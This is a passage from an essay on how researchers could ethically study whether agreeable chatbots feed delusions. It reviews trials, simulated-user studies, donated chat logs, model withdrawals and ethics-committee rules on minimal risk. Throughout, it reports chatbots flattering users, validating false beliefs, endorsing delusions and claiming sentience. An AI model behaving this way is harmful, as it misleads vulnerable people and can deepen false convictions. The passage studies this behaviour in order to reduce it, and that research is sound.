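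The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the study's other main outcomes, which were intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people, and a tendency to rate oneself above average. People who used it were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral chatbot, although they were more certain than people who used the challenging one. The lack of difference from the neutral chatbot is mildly reassuring, because certainty is the measure closest to delusional conviction. But the conversations were about everyday dilemmas, and the chatbot kept no memory between them.

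Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, and most returned about a month later to answer more questions. They randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, and also randomised whether the conversations were about personal matters or UK politics and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations.

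People found the chatbot most engaging, and were most attached to it, at λ = 0.5. Both measures were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting. Researchers often limit risk by starting with a weak exposure and raising it gradually, on the assumption that each step up brings a larger effect, but this assumption failed for attachment. Everyday exposure was not especially mild. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models and placed the median model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

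After four weeks, people with the warmer chatbots scored about five points higher than those with the colder ones on a 100-point measure of whether they believed AI is actually conscious. The difference was 11 points for how conscious AI seems. The effect on belief rose steadily with λ rather than peaking in the middle. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

This result is the most relevant to delusion, because some of the users in the case reports became convinced that their chatbot was conscious. It is still far from a delusion, since most participants continued to think that AI was not conscious. But it shows that a few minutes a day with a chatbot can shift such a belief, and that repetition may matter more than any one conversation. Kirk and colleagues measured the belief at the end of the four weeks, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted.

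A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied agreeableness less directly (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some used text, some a neutral voice, and some an engaging voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

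The text version had no such instructions, yet it validated users' feelings most often, in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one. An arm's description can therefore be a poor guide to what its participants received.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so the trial cannot show that longer use was the cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether changes across the whole sample came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

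*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using Replika, a companion chatbot, with playing word games. The researchers assigned 183 people to do one or the other for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers did not assign them to see it that way.

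### How the teams protected participants

The table compares four of these trials. Its last column lists only protections that the papers themselves describe. A trial may have had others, because teams may put further details in a supplement, as Kirk and colleagues did with their full ethics procedure.

| Trial | Sample | Duration | What the researchers varied | Main outcomes | Exclusions | Protections described |
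|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 US adults, 800 of them in live chats | One written reply, or one chat of eight rounds | Approval or disapproval of the user's actions | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends, trust in the chatbot | In the live chats, people with no similar quarrel to recall or who failed an attention check | Ethics committee approval, consent, relatively low-stakes conflicts, debriefing |
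| Fang and colleagues | 981 US adults who finished, of 2,539 enrolled | 28 days, at least five minutes a day | Text or voice, style of voice, topic | Loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use | People who missed sessions or surveys, wrote very little or used the wrong mode | Ethics committee approval, consent, mental health resources, monitoring for extreme use, off-boarding |
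| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 UK adults in two trials | One session, or weekday conversations for four weeks | Relationship-seeking (by steering vector), topic, memory | Appeal, attachment, wellbeing, beliefs about AI | People who failed attention or engagement checks before assignment | Two ethics reviews, consent, "Report Harm" button, weekly debriefs, off-boarding |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest study | 1,364 US adults | 12 conversations over three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Preference for AI advice, feeling understood by people, humility, self-enhancement | People who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast | Ethics committee approval, consent |

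The exclusions in the table mainly protect the data by removing people who do not read the questions or do not do the task. That is sensible when the outcome is an average rating, but in a trial designed to detect harm, the same rules could remove the people most important to study. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial, 1,558 did not finish it. Many probably got bored or busy, but anyone who stopped answering surveys because they were becoming unwell would also be missing from the results. Kirk and colleagues kept about 91% of those who had at least one conversation, and 84% of the people with a chatbot in Ibrahim's study completed all 12 sessions. Even with retention that high, a team studying delusions would need to contact everyone who dropped out and find out why.

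Participants in Kirk's trials could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation to end the session and alert the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. This suggests that few conversations caused obvious distress, but it is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because people must recognise a harm before they can report it. Someone who believes that a chatbot has helped her make a great discovery has no reason to press the button. In Cheng's experiments, people rated the chatbot that agreed with them higher on quality and trust. A trial of an even more agreeable chatbot would therefore need someone other than the participant to watch for signs of harm.

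Fang and colleagues monitored how long people used ChatGPT each day. They saw no extreme use, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. Usage time is easy to measure, and monitoring it might have identified some of the people in the case reports, who talked for hours, but it would miss a short, harmful conversation.

Both four-week trials also had an off-boarding procedure. In Kirk's, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and gave people resources on relationships with AI. The ending needed care because stopping the exposure, normally the safest thing a researcher can do, could itself be distressing. When participants in the month-long trial learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, 44% said goodbye to their chatbot, without extra pay for the time. People who had only one session said goodbye much less often. Participants with warmer chatbots were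 also sadder each week when their conversations ended.

### Average effects and rare harms

These trials suggest that an agreeable chatbot has modest effects on the average adult. One conversation can make people surer that they were right, at least compared with talking to a chatbot that tells them they were wrong. A few weeks of use can make a chatbot seem a slightly better source of advice and other people slightly less satisfying. Neither Kirk nor Ibrahim found that the warmer or more sycophantic chatbots changed people's general emotional wellbeing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects held up when they accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI. That is a fair reading of the mild effects they measured, but it doesn't show that severe harm is spread as evenly.

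The same average change can result from very different changes in individuals. In Ibrahim's study, the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction could mean that everyone in the sycophantic arm was a little less satisfied, or that one person in twenty fell by almost four points on a seven-point scale while nobody else changed. A rare harm might not visibly affect the average. If a chatbot moved one person in a thousand from the bottom of a seven-point scale of conviction to the top, the average would rise by 0.006 points, which none of these trials could have detected.

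Ibrahim's trial was also too small to detect a rise in severe cases by counting them. It had 1,364 people in four groups, or roughly 340 per group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, each group would have on average about a quarter of one such person a week, and still fewer than one if sycophancy tripled the rate. The main outcomes of these trials also did not include delusions or psychotic-like experiences, which are milder and often passing forms of psychotic symptoms in people without a psychotic illness. A participant could have developed them without any change in the published results.

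Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. But these tests also compare group averages, and they did not cover the traits that ketamine researchers screened for, such as having a parent or sibling with a psychotic disorder.

The doses were also low. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over the month. Someone in a delusional spiral might spend that long on a single idea in one night, after little sleep. Small effects at the trial dose do not show what happens at the higher dose, especially since Kirk's results suggest that the dose curve can have a different shape for each outcome.

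Kirk and colleagues came closest to looking beyond average effects, by grouping participants by how they changed. Over the month, 23% came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. When they compared warm chatbots and personal topics with cold chatbots and politics, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

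These numbers are more useful to an ethics committee than a shift of a few points, because the committee can use them to estimate how many people the exposure might harm. But the main analysis sorted people only by the direction of their change, so a tiny shift counted as much as a large one. To study delusions this way, researchers would have to count only changes that a clinician would recognise as harmful, and they might find none among a few thousand people.

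## Designs that expose people to less

The trials so far used low doses and measured mild outcomes, so a team looking for serious harm might want to make the chatbot more agreeable or the conversations longer. But Rosenstein's rule that a provocation should be no stronger than necessary also applies to the choice of design, so the team should use the least harmful exposure that can answer its question.

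How much exposure a study needs depends on what researchers want to learn. They can study how a chatbot responds to a deluded user without involving one. They do need people to test whether a chatbot's agreement makes people surer of false beliefs, but the beliefs can be trivial. A developer deciding whether to make a product less agreeable can test the change on some of its users without making the product more agreeable for anyone.

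### Simulated users

In the safest studies, a language model plays the user, so there are no participants. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia and hearing voices. They gave a model five of each person's posts and told it to imitate the writer. Each simulated user then had a 34-turn conversation with a chatbot, while a classifier scored how delusional the language of each turn was, from 0 to 1. The scores rose as the conversations went on. Simulated users built from forums about cooking or engineering had lower scores, which stayed flat or fell.

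In another version, the researchers told the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply, and the scores fell instead of rising. The simulated users were the same, so the chatbot's replies must have caused the difference. But these users were also language models, which tend to go along with what they read, so they may take up or drop a delusional theme more readily than a person would. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations stress tests and do not claim they reproduce what happens to real users. *SimAI* (2026), which simulated 42 vulnerable users, also leaves open whether its findings generalise to real people.

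Simulation is more informative about the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a fictional user who became convinced over 116 turns that the world was a computer simulation. The researchers then gave five models the conversation as though each had written the chatbot's half, and tested how they replied. When given more of the conversation, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. A team that tests its chatbots only in short conversations could therefore overestimate or underestimate their safety. It can check this with longer simulated conversations before involving any participants.

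### Donated chat logs

Researchers can also study conversations that people have already had. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from the Human Line Project. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view in 78% of a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages.

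These logs show real spirals in more detail than any trial could ethically reproduce, and the main new risk to the donors is to their privacy. The logs do not show what effect the sycophancy had because, like the Human Line Project's written accounts, they include nobody who stayed well. The researchers also counted summarising the user's words as sycophancy, which chatbots do in many ordinary conversations. The finding about romantic messages is also ambiguous, since such messages may keep people talking, or people who are about to have a long conversation may be more likely to send them.

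*The Dynamics of Delusion* provides somewhat better evidence of causation because it uses the order of the messages in 19 users' logs. It tested whether the chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's, after accounting for what the user had already written. They did, and a statistical model that included this influence fitted the data much better than one without it. However, this kind of prediction, known as Granger causality, can occur without any real effect. Suppose a user is becoming manic over the course of a night. Her messages grow wilder, and the chatbot's replies grow wilder in response. Those replies provide more information about her state, so they help to predict her next message even if they have no effect on her.

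The same paper says in its limitations section that it would be unethical to evoke long delusional episodes like those in the logs. This claim is much easier to defend than the paper's other one, which is too broad. There it says that an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behaviour would provide the best evidence but would be unethical. The narrower claim leaves room for experiments that aim at something milder or that reduce people's exposure.

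Researchers can also test new chatbots on old logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Part of that drop arises because the researchers looked for conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50%. The method cannot show whether a better reply would have helped the user, because the user's next message is already fixed.

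### When a company changes the model

In a natural experiment, researchers compare what happens to people when something outside the researchers' control changes their exposure. Changes in GPT-4o's availability provide several opportunities for such studies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash, and scheduled a further withdrawal for February 2026.

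If GPT-4o's agreeableness contributed to delusions, new cases among its users should have fallen when a less agreeable model replaced it. A before-and-after comparison would also reflect anything else that changed at the time, so researchers would need a second group, such as users of another company's chatbot. Suppose new cases fell from 10 to 6 per 100,000 among GPT-4o users and from 10 to 9 in the other group. The replacement would then have prevented an estimated 3 cases per 100,000, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

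Few researchers outside the companies could get the data for this. Hospital records might not show which model a patient used, and the 28 cases that Bergson's team found would mean very few in any one month. Public posts are easier to collect. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o and long before the subject attracted much public attention. The timing suggests a link to the release, but the posts are about attachment rather than delusions, and GPT-4o differed from earlier models in more than its agreeableness.

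Taking a model away can also cause distress. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests against GPT-4o's removal, in which some users wrote as if they had lost a trusted colleague. If people's mental health worsened after the change, researchers would have to separate the effect of losing the old model from the effect of using a less agreeable one.

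### A belief that nobody cares about

None of these methods lets researchers change what a real person sees. The gentlest way to do that is to choose a belief that does not matter to that person. Batista and Griffiths (2026) did this with an old puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is easy to think of a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants typed their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new example.

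The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of GPT-5.1. One chose examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two". Another chose examples that did not fit the guess but obeyed the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third used a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed. A fourth praised the participant's thinking but had no instructions about examples. The fifth, the default version, had instructions only to run the game.

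With random examples, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% with the default chatbot. The rate was 14.1% with examples that contradicted people's guesses, 11.8% with praise and 8.4% with examples that fitted their guesses. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with fitting examples. It fell by 20.6 points with contradicting examples and 56.8 with random ones.

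Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why even a rational person could be misled. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to *p(d|h)p(h)*, which is how well the hypothesis predicts the data multiplied by how likely it seemed before. Suppose a participant thinks the rules "goes up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and the second rule allows ten times as many examples as the first. If the examples are random, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under "goes up by two", so she should be 91% sure of that rule after one such example and 99% sure after two. But the chatbot picked those examples because they fitted her guess, so they are no evidence for it. Random even numbers would probably have refuted it at once.

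The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. Most of the 62-point gap in confidence arose because random examples showed people that they were wrong, so the chatbot mainly kept people from seeing evidence that would have made them less certain. More people also left the random arm before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% for fitting examples), but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

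Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves just like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Their evidence for this is weaker, because under the test they used, discovery rates could have differed by almost 12 percentage points and still counted as equivalent. That is about twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

The game is about as harmless as an experiment on false belief can be. It took the typical participant 5.4 minutes, and researchers can correct a wrong guess by revealing the rule. But someone who guesses wrongly about three numbers has no emotional stake in the guess and has not built her life around it. Participants also got all their evidence from the chatbot, which is not how people usually make decisions.

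That last difference seems to matter. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as investments and gifts. Before deciding, some talked to a default chatbot, some to a more sycophantic one, and some to none. The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also supplied useful facts and counterarguments. The more sycophantic version reduced this benefit but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

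People who used the default chatbot also became more confident, and they became more accurate on questions with right answers. A trial that uses overconfidence as its proxy outcome has to compare confidence with accuracy, because greater accuracy could justify a rise in confidence. For delusions, the number game may be the better model of someone who talks all night to a chatbot and to nobody else, while the decision tasks may be the better model of someone who uses one alongside friends and other sources.

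### Making the chatbot less agreeable

To study people's own beliefs over weeks, researchers could make a chatbot less agreeable instead of more, so that nobody uses one more agreeable than the version already on the market. One group would use the product with its default behaviour, and the other would use a version that agrees less. If the second group ends up with fewer or weaker false beliefs, the default level of agreement was contributing to such beliefs.

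Instructions can make a model less sycophantic than its default. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic ones. On a test where 50% would be neutral, the default agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time and the accuracy-first version 54.8%. Two hundred people then each discussed questions such as the four-day working week with one of these versions. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. This evidence is tentative, because the overall result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of outcomes, and average confidence did not differ. It is also unclear whether lower confidence is an improvement when a question has no correct answer.

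A trial meant to lower exposure avoids adding risk only if participants use the chatbot no more than they otherwise would. Asking someone who chats twice a week to chat every day raises her exposure, even if she gets the standard chatbot. Researchers should recruit existing users and let them decide how much to use it. The default arm should also get the product people use now. Bringing back GPT-4o for comparison would raise the exposure of anyone who has since moved to a less agreeable model.

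People in the default arm still use a product that the researchers suspect is harmful. This is defensible while the suspicion is unproven, since they would be using the product anyway and the less agreeable version may have drawbacks too. The defence weakens as evidence of harm builds up, and it never justifies watching a participant become ill without helping her. If the less agreeable version turns out to be better, researchers can offer it to everyone at the end.

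A more serious scientific problem is that the trial may miss effects that appear only at high doses. Naveed and Fain also tested whether their chatbots stayed accurate when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. A lowering trial would compare only the first two versions, so it couldn't show the effects of the much larger drop from 59.6% to 8.7%. If delusions form only when a chatbot gives in almost every time, neither arm would produce them, and the trial would find no difference. Recruiting people who already talk to chatbots for hours would help, because their exposure is already high.

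Rare outcomes are also harder to study by reducing exposure than by increasing it. To detect a halving of the background rate in one week, a trial would need about 67,000 people in each arm, roughly twice as many as it would need to detect a doubling, because there are fewer cases to count.

People may also leave the less agreeable arm. On a five-point scale, participants rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot about three-quarters of a point less respectful than the default. They also found it less satisfying and less trustworthy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who leave may be the ones who most want agreement, and whom a less agreeable chatbot might therefore have helped most. Researchers should still count them in their assigned arm, which will make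 the effect look smaller but keep the comparison fair.

### Whether disagreement can do harm

A less agreeable chatbot may also pose a risk to someone who already holds a delusion. In *Resist the negation reflex*, Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016) note a widespread belief among therapists that confronting delusions is counterproductive. They explain it by reactance, the resistance people feel when others press them to change their minds. A delusion may also support someone's self-esteem or sense of control, and *Motive-oriented therapeutic relationship building for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* warns that disputing the delusion directly can threaten both.

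Even so, psychiatrists often question delusions. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* examined 14 meetings with newly admitted patients and found that psychiatrists commonly challenged delusions directly or offered alternative explanations. According to a later review, *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, this often made the patients defensive. That partly supports the worry, but a defensive reply in one meeting does not show that the delusion became stronger. An older article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, *Delusions*, argues that patients are less certain of their delusions than doctors had assumed, and that confrontation may help some patients. Whether it helps may depend on how convinced the person is and how far the delusion has developed. On this view, the danger is greatest for people with entrenched beliefs,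 and someone who is only beginning to wonder might benefit.

A sudden change in a familiar chatbot could be worse than disagreement from a stranger. Many of the users Moore and colleagues studied feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, which they believed was conscious, and these fears seemed to feed delusions about the developers. One user threatened to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. If a trial abruptly made such a person's chatbot less affectionate, he might take the change as proof that his fears were justified.

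A trial could reduce this risk by having the chatbot admit its own part in what went wrong before it redirects the user. The safer chatbots tested by Nicholls and colleagues often did this so that Lee would not feel betrayed. The approach is sensible, but a researcher was playing Lee, so nobody knows whether a deluded person would accept it. A trial could also lower agreeableness in small steps, and have the chatbot stop endorsing a belief but not argue against it. It should keep the chatbot's warmth constant, perhaps with a steering vector. Naveed and Fain did not control for tone, so they could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

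### Moving up in stages

Drug developers test a compound in cells and animals before they give it to people. Chatbot researchers could also work in stages, with a condition to meet before moving on to the next.

The team would first test every version of the chatbot without participants, using simulated and replayed conversations at least as long as the ones they plan to allow. The tests need to be this long because chatbots can become less safe as a conversation goes on. In *DelusionEval*, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The team should continue only if the versions still differ in agreeableness late in a conversation and none of them encourages self-harm.

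The next stage would use existing records. Chat logs can suggest which chatbot behaviours to test and how long the conversations need to be. If the data clearly showed that delusions fell after a company changed models, developers could act on that and might not need a trial. If the records suggest harm but leave the cause uncertain, there is a case for an experiment.

That experiment should start with trivial beliefs. The number game has shown that a default chatbot can keep people confident in a wrong answer, so a team could test whether this still happens over several sessions and when people have other sources of evidence. If the effect disappears, the case for experimenting on beliefs that matter to people becomes much weaker. If it persists, its size will help the team work out how many participants a longer trial needs.

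The next step would be a lowering trial, which makes the chatbot less agreeable for some existing users. If this reduced false beliefs, developers would have good reason to change the product, and researchers would not need to make anyone's chatbot more agreeable to demonstrate the effect. If the trial showed no effect, the team should check the transcripts to see how much agreement people received and whether the arms really differed.

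Raising agreeableness above the default is justified only if the lowering trial leaves an important question open, logs or other records contain signs of harm at doses that trial did not reach, and the answer would change what developers or regulators do. Even then, the first participants should have short conversations about minor beliefs with a chatbot only slightly more agreeable than the default. The researchers should not increase the dose until they have followed those people long enough to know that any false beliefs have faded.

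## How much risk an ethics committee can allow

Suppose a university team wants to skip the earlier stages. It proposes to give 1,000 adults a chatbot far more agreeable than the products on the market, and another 1,000 the default version. Participants would talk to their chatbot at home every day for four weeks about anything they like. The team would then measure how firmly they hold beliefs that the evidence does not support.

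In the United States, an ethics committee would judge this protocol by the Common Rule, the federal rules on human research published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects*. These rules cover research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so they do not apply to every company. Within that scope, they apply to anyone whose surroundings a researcher changes in order to study them. Replacing someone's chatbot with a more agreeable one is such a change, so the team needs either an exemption or the committee's approval.

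### Whether the study can avoid full review

Some research is exempt from full review because it is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The University of Chicago's *Notification of Exempt Determination* (2025) exempted a pilot study of chatbot use in obsessive-compulsive disorder and rated it minimal risk. That exemption covers research that involves only tests, surveys, interviews or the observation of public behaviour. Researchers can use it to ask people with a psychiatric disorder about their chatbot use, but not to change the chatbots.

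Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researchers must also have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule gives online games and puzzles as examples. The 2-4-6 number game, which took the typical participant about five minutes, would probably qualify.

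The four-week protocol does not qualify for the exemption because it is not brief. SACHRP, the HHS advisory committee on research protections, says that the intervention should last between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day (HHS, 2017). In one of its examples, nursing-home staff play music every night for two weeks in the rooms of residents who have agreed to it. The committee considers the music benign but denies the exemption because two weeks is too long. SACHRP describes its documents as advisory rather than official policy, but it would be hard to read "brief" as including 28 days.

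Even if the team cut the trial to one afternoon, it would still have to show that the exposure was harmless, which is difficult when it is running the trial because it suspects harm. SACHRP discusses a similar case, in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team rejects them. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but the study does not qualify, because it sets out to make them feel rejected and many will feel ashamed or humiliated. A session meant to strengthen a false belief about someone's own life would face the same objection.

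A study that is not exempt may still qualify for expedited review, in which the committee's chair or an experienced member can approve it without a meeting. To qualify, the study must pose minimal risk and be a type of research on a federal list. Otherwise, the protocol goes to the full committee, which has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The committee can invite specialists to advise without voting, and for this protocol it should invite a psychiatrist who treats psychosis.

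Whether a study is minimal risk therefore determines how closely a committee reviews it and whether researchers may ask to waive consent. A committee can still approve greater risks for adults who consent to them, as committees did for ketamine studies.

### Whose daily life sets the standard

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than in daily life or routine examinations. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that tend to agree with them, so the team could argue that being flattered by a chatbot is part of daily life and that its trial exposes people to nothing unusual.

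This does not work for the protocol as written, because its chatbot is much more agreeable than the ones people use. If the team made it only as agreeable as the most flattering product on the market, the answer would depend on whose daily life counts.

In a 2008 letter to HHS, SACHRP advised committees to compare a study's risks with those in the life of "the average person" in the general population, rather than in the lives of the people who will take part. An appendix applies this to a study of leukaemia patients who have had several bone marrow biopsies and would have three more for research. Biopsies are part of these patients' lives, but three more would still be above minimal risk. Another example concerns villages devastated by a tsunami and civil unrest, where life is so dangerous that almost any study would count as minimal risk if the villagers' own lives set the standard.

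*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* raises the same problem about children in war zones, and notes that South Africa's Medical Research Council refers instead to daily life in "a stable society". The University of Washington's policy on *minimal risk* also applies an absolute standard, and counts psychological harm. Under this standard, researchers can't justify exposing a person to a sycophantic chatbot under a lighter review just because she already talks to one all night.

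However, a standard based on the average person could still change with the products people use. If a company made its chatbot more harmful and most people used it, the chatbot's risks would become part of average daily life, and more experiments would count as minimal risk.

To avoid this, we need a reason why the risks of daily life are acceptable, beyond the fact that people put up with them. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) argues that people accept these risks as reasonable given the lives they want to lead. Binik is replying to the bioethicist David Wendler, who objected that people mostly ignore everyday risks, and that this habit cannot justify imposing similar risks in research. But parents who learned the true rate of road accidents would probably still drive their children to the grocery store. Binik is writing about children, who cannot give their own consent,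 but the argument also bears on what minimal risk should mean for adults.

Some of the risk of using a chatbot may be reasonable to accept in this sense, because chatbots are useful. It is harder to say this of the risk from sycophancy, because a chatbot can help someone write a letter without telling her that her dead brother left a digital copy of himself. OpenAI itself called the sycophancy of its April 2025 update excessive. Users also can't have judged the risk reasonable, because nobody has measured it yet. If Binik is right about why daily risks are acceptable, a harmful product's popularity is not enough to make its risks the standard for what a committee can allow.

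Binik also discusses a defence called risk replacement, according to which an hour in a study replaces an hour of ordinary life that carried similar risks. But some of a study's effects outlast the hour. A child who takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling faces the risks of both. Similarly, a participant who forms a false belief during a chatbot trial still holds it when she goes home, where she may discuss it with her own chatbot.

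People's existing use of chatbots matters more when a committee works out how much risk the trial adds. Under the Common Rule, committees should leave out the risks of therapies that participants would receive anyway. A chatbot is not usually a therapy, but the same reasoning seems fair. Assigning someone to the default version adds almost no risk if she would have spent the same hours with it anyway. In the agreeable arm, the trial is responsible for the whole difference in risk between the two versions.

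Familiarity with chatbots might also make people less vulnerable to them. SACHRP sometimes accepts this kind of argument. It judges a three-hour psychiatric interview to be minimal risk for stable outpatients with schizophrenia, partly because they are used to such interviews and find them less stressful than other people might. But it points out that a biopsy is no less likely to cause bleeding in someone who has had one before. We don't know which case chatbot use resembles more. Regular users may learn to discount flattery, but Ms. A's understanding of how language models worked did not protect her.

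SACHRP describes an exercise study that is minimal risk for young athletes but not for people over 65 with risk factors for heart disease. If the study includes both groups, the whole study is above minimal risk. A trial that recruits 2,000 adults without psychiatric screening will also include some people at much higher risk than the rest. The four-week protocol should therefore count as more than minimal risk and go to the full committee. A single session in which screened participants use a chatbot no more agreeable than a commercial one is harder to classify. A helpful test for such cases, from the University of Portland's guidance on *Minimal Risk*, is whether the project causes, or tries to cause, a significant and long-term negative change in someone's behaviour or attitudes.

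European rules partly avoid the dispute. According to *Non-beneficial pediatric research*, a Council of Europe protocol defines minimal risk as an expected effect on health that is at most "very slight and temporary". The definition makes no reference to daily life, so a product's popularity has no bearing on whether its risk is minimal. However, it applies to research on people who cannot consent, and the UK has not joined the underlying convention. The route to approval differs too. In the UK, one of the National Health Service's own committees reviews a study that recruits patients through the service, while a university committee would usually review a trial on ordinary users. The EU's regulation on clinical trials covers medicines, so national law and local committees largely decide how to review a chatbot trial.

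### What the full committee has to weigh

The full committee can approve the protocol only if it meets every criterion in the Common Rule. The first requires researchers to minimise risk by using a sound design that does not expose people to risk unnecessarily. The protocol as written fails this criterion because the team has not shown that it needs such an agreeable chatbot, or that it could not learn the same thing by making a chatbot less agreeable. The committee would probably ask the team to try the less agreeable chatbot first.

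The risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge. Participants in the agreeable arm can expect no health benefit, so the importance of the knowledge has to justify the whole risk. The protocol could pass this test if the trial is likely to give a useful answer. Under the rule, committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results as a risk of the research. For example, a committee should not refuse the study for fear that the findings will lead to bad regulation.

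The remaining criteria concern fair selection, consent, safety monitoring and privacy. A leak is a serious risk here because the transcripts may contain people's most private beliefs, but it is also the easiest risk to reduce. SACHRP discusses a study of memory in people dependent on cocaine, where the tests are harmless but a leak could get participants fired or prosecuted. SACHRP would consider the study minimal risk if the data had strong protections. Similar protections would make the transcripts safer but would not reduce the risk of delusion.

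Committees must also require extra safeguards when participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The rule's examples include children, prisoners and people with an impaired ability to make decisions. In a chatbot trial, though, the most important vulnerability is susceptibility to the harm being studied. Someone whose mother has schizophrenia is more likely than most people to become psychotic, but she may be fully able to decide whether to take part, so the provision need not apply to her. In its 2008 letter, SACHRP covers her better by asking committees to consider how susceptible participants are to the particular harm. The provision may also become relevant during the trial, because a participant who is becoming deluded may be less able to make her own decisions than when she enrolled.

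### Why equipoise fits poorly

In medicine, people often justify randomised trials by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor should not knowingly give a patient the worse treatment, so she can let chance decide only if nobody knows which treatment is worse. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that disagreement among experts is enough, even if the individual doctor thinks she knows which treatment is better.

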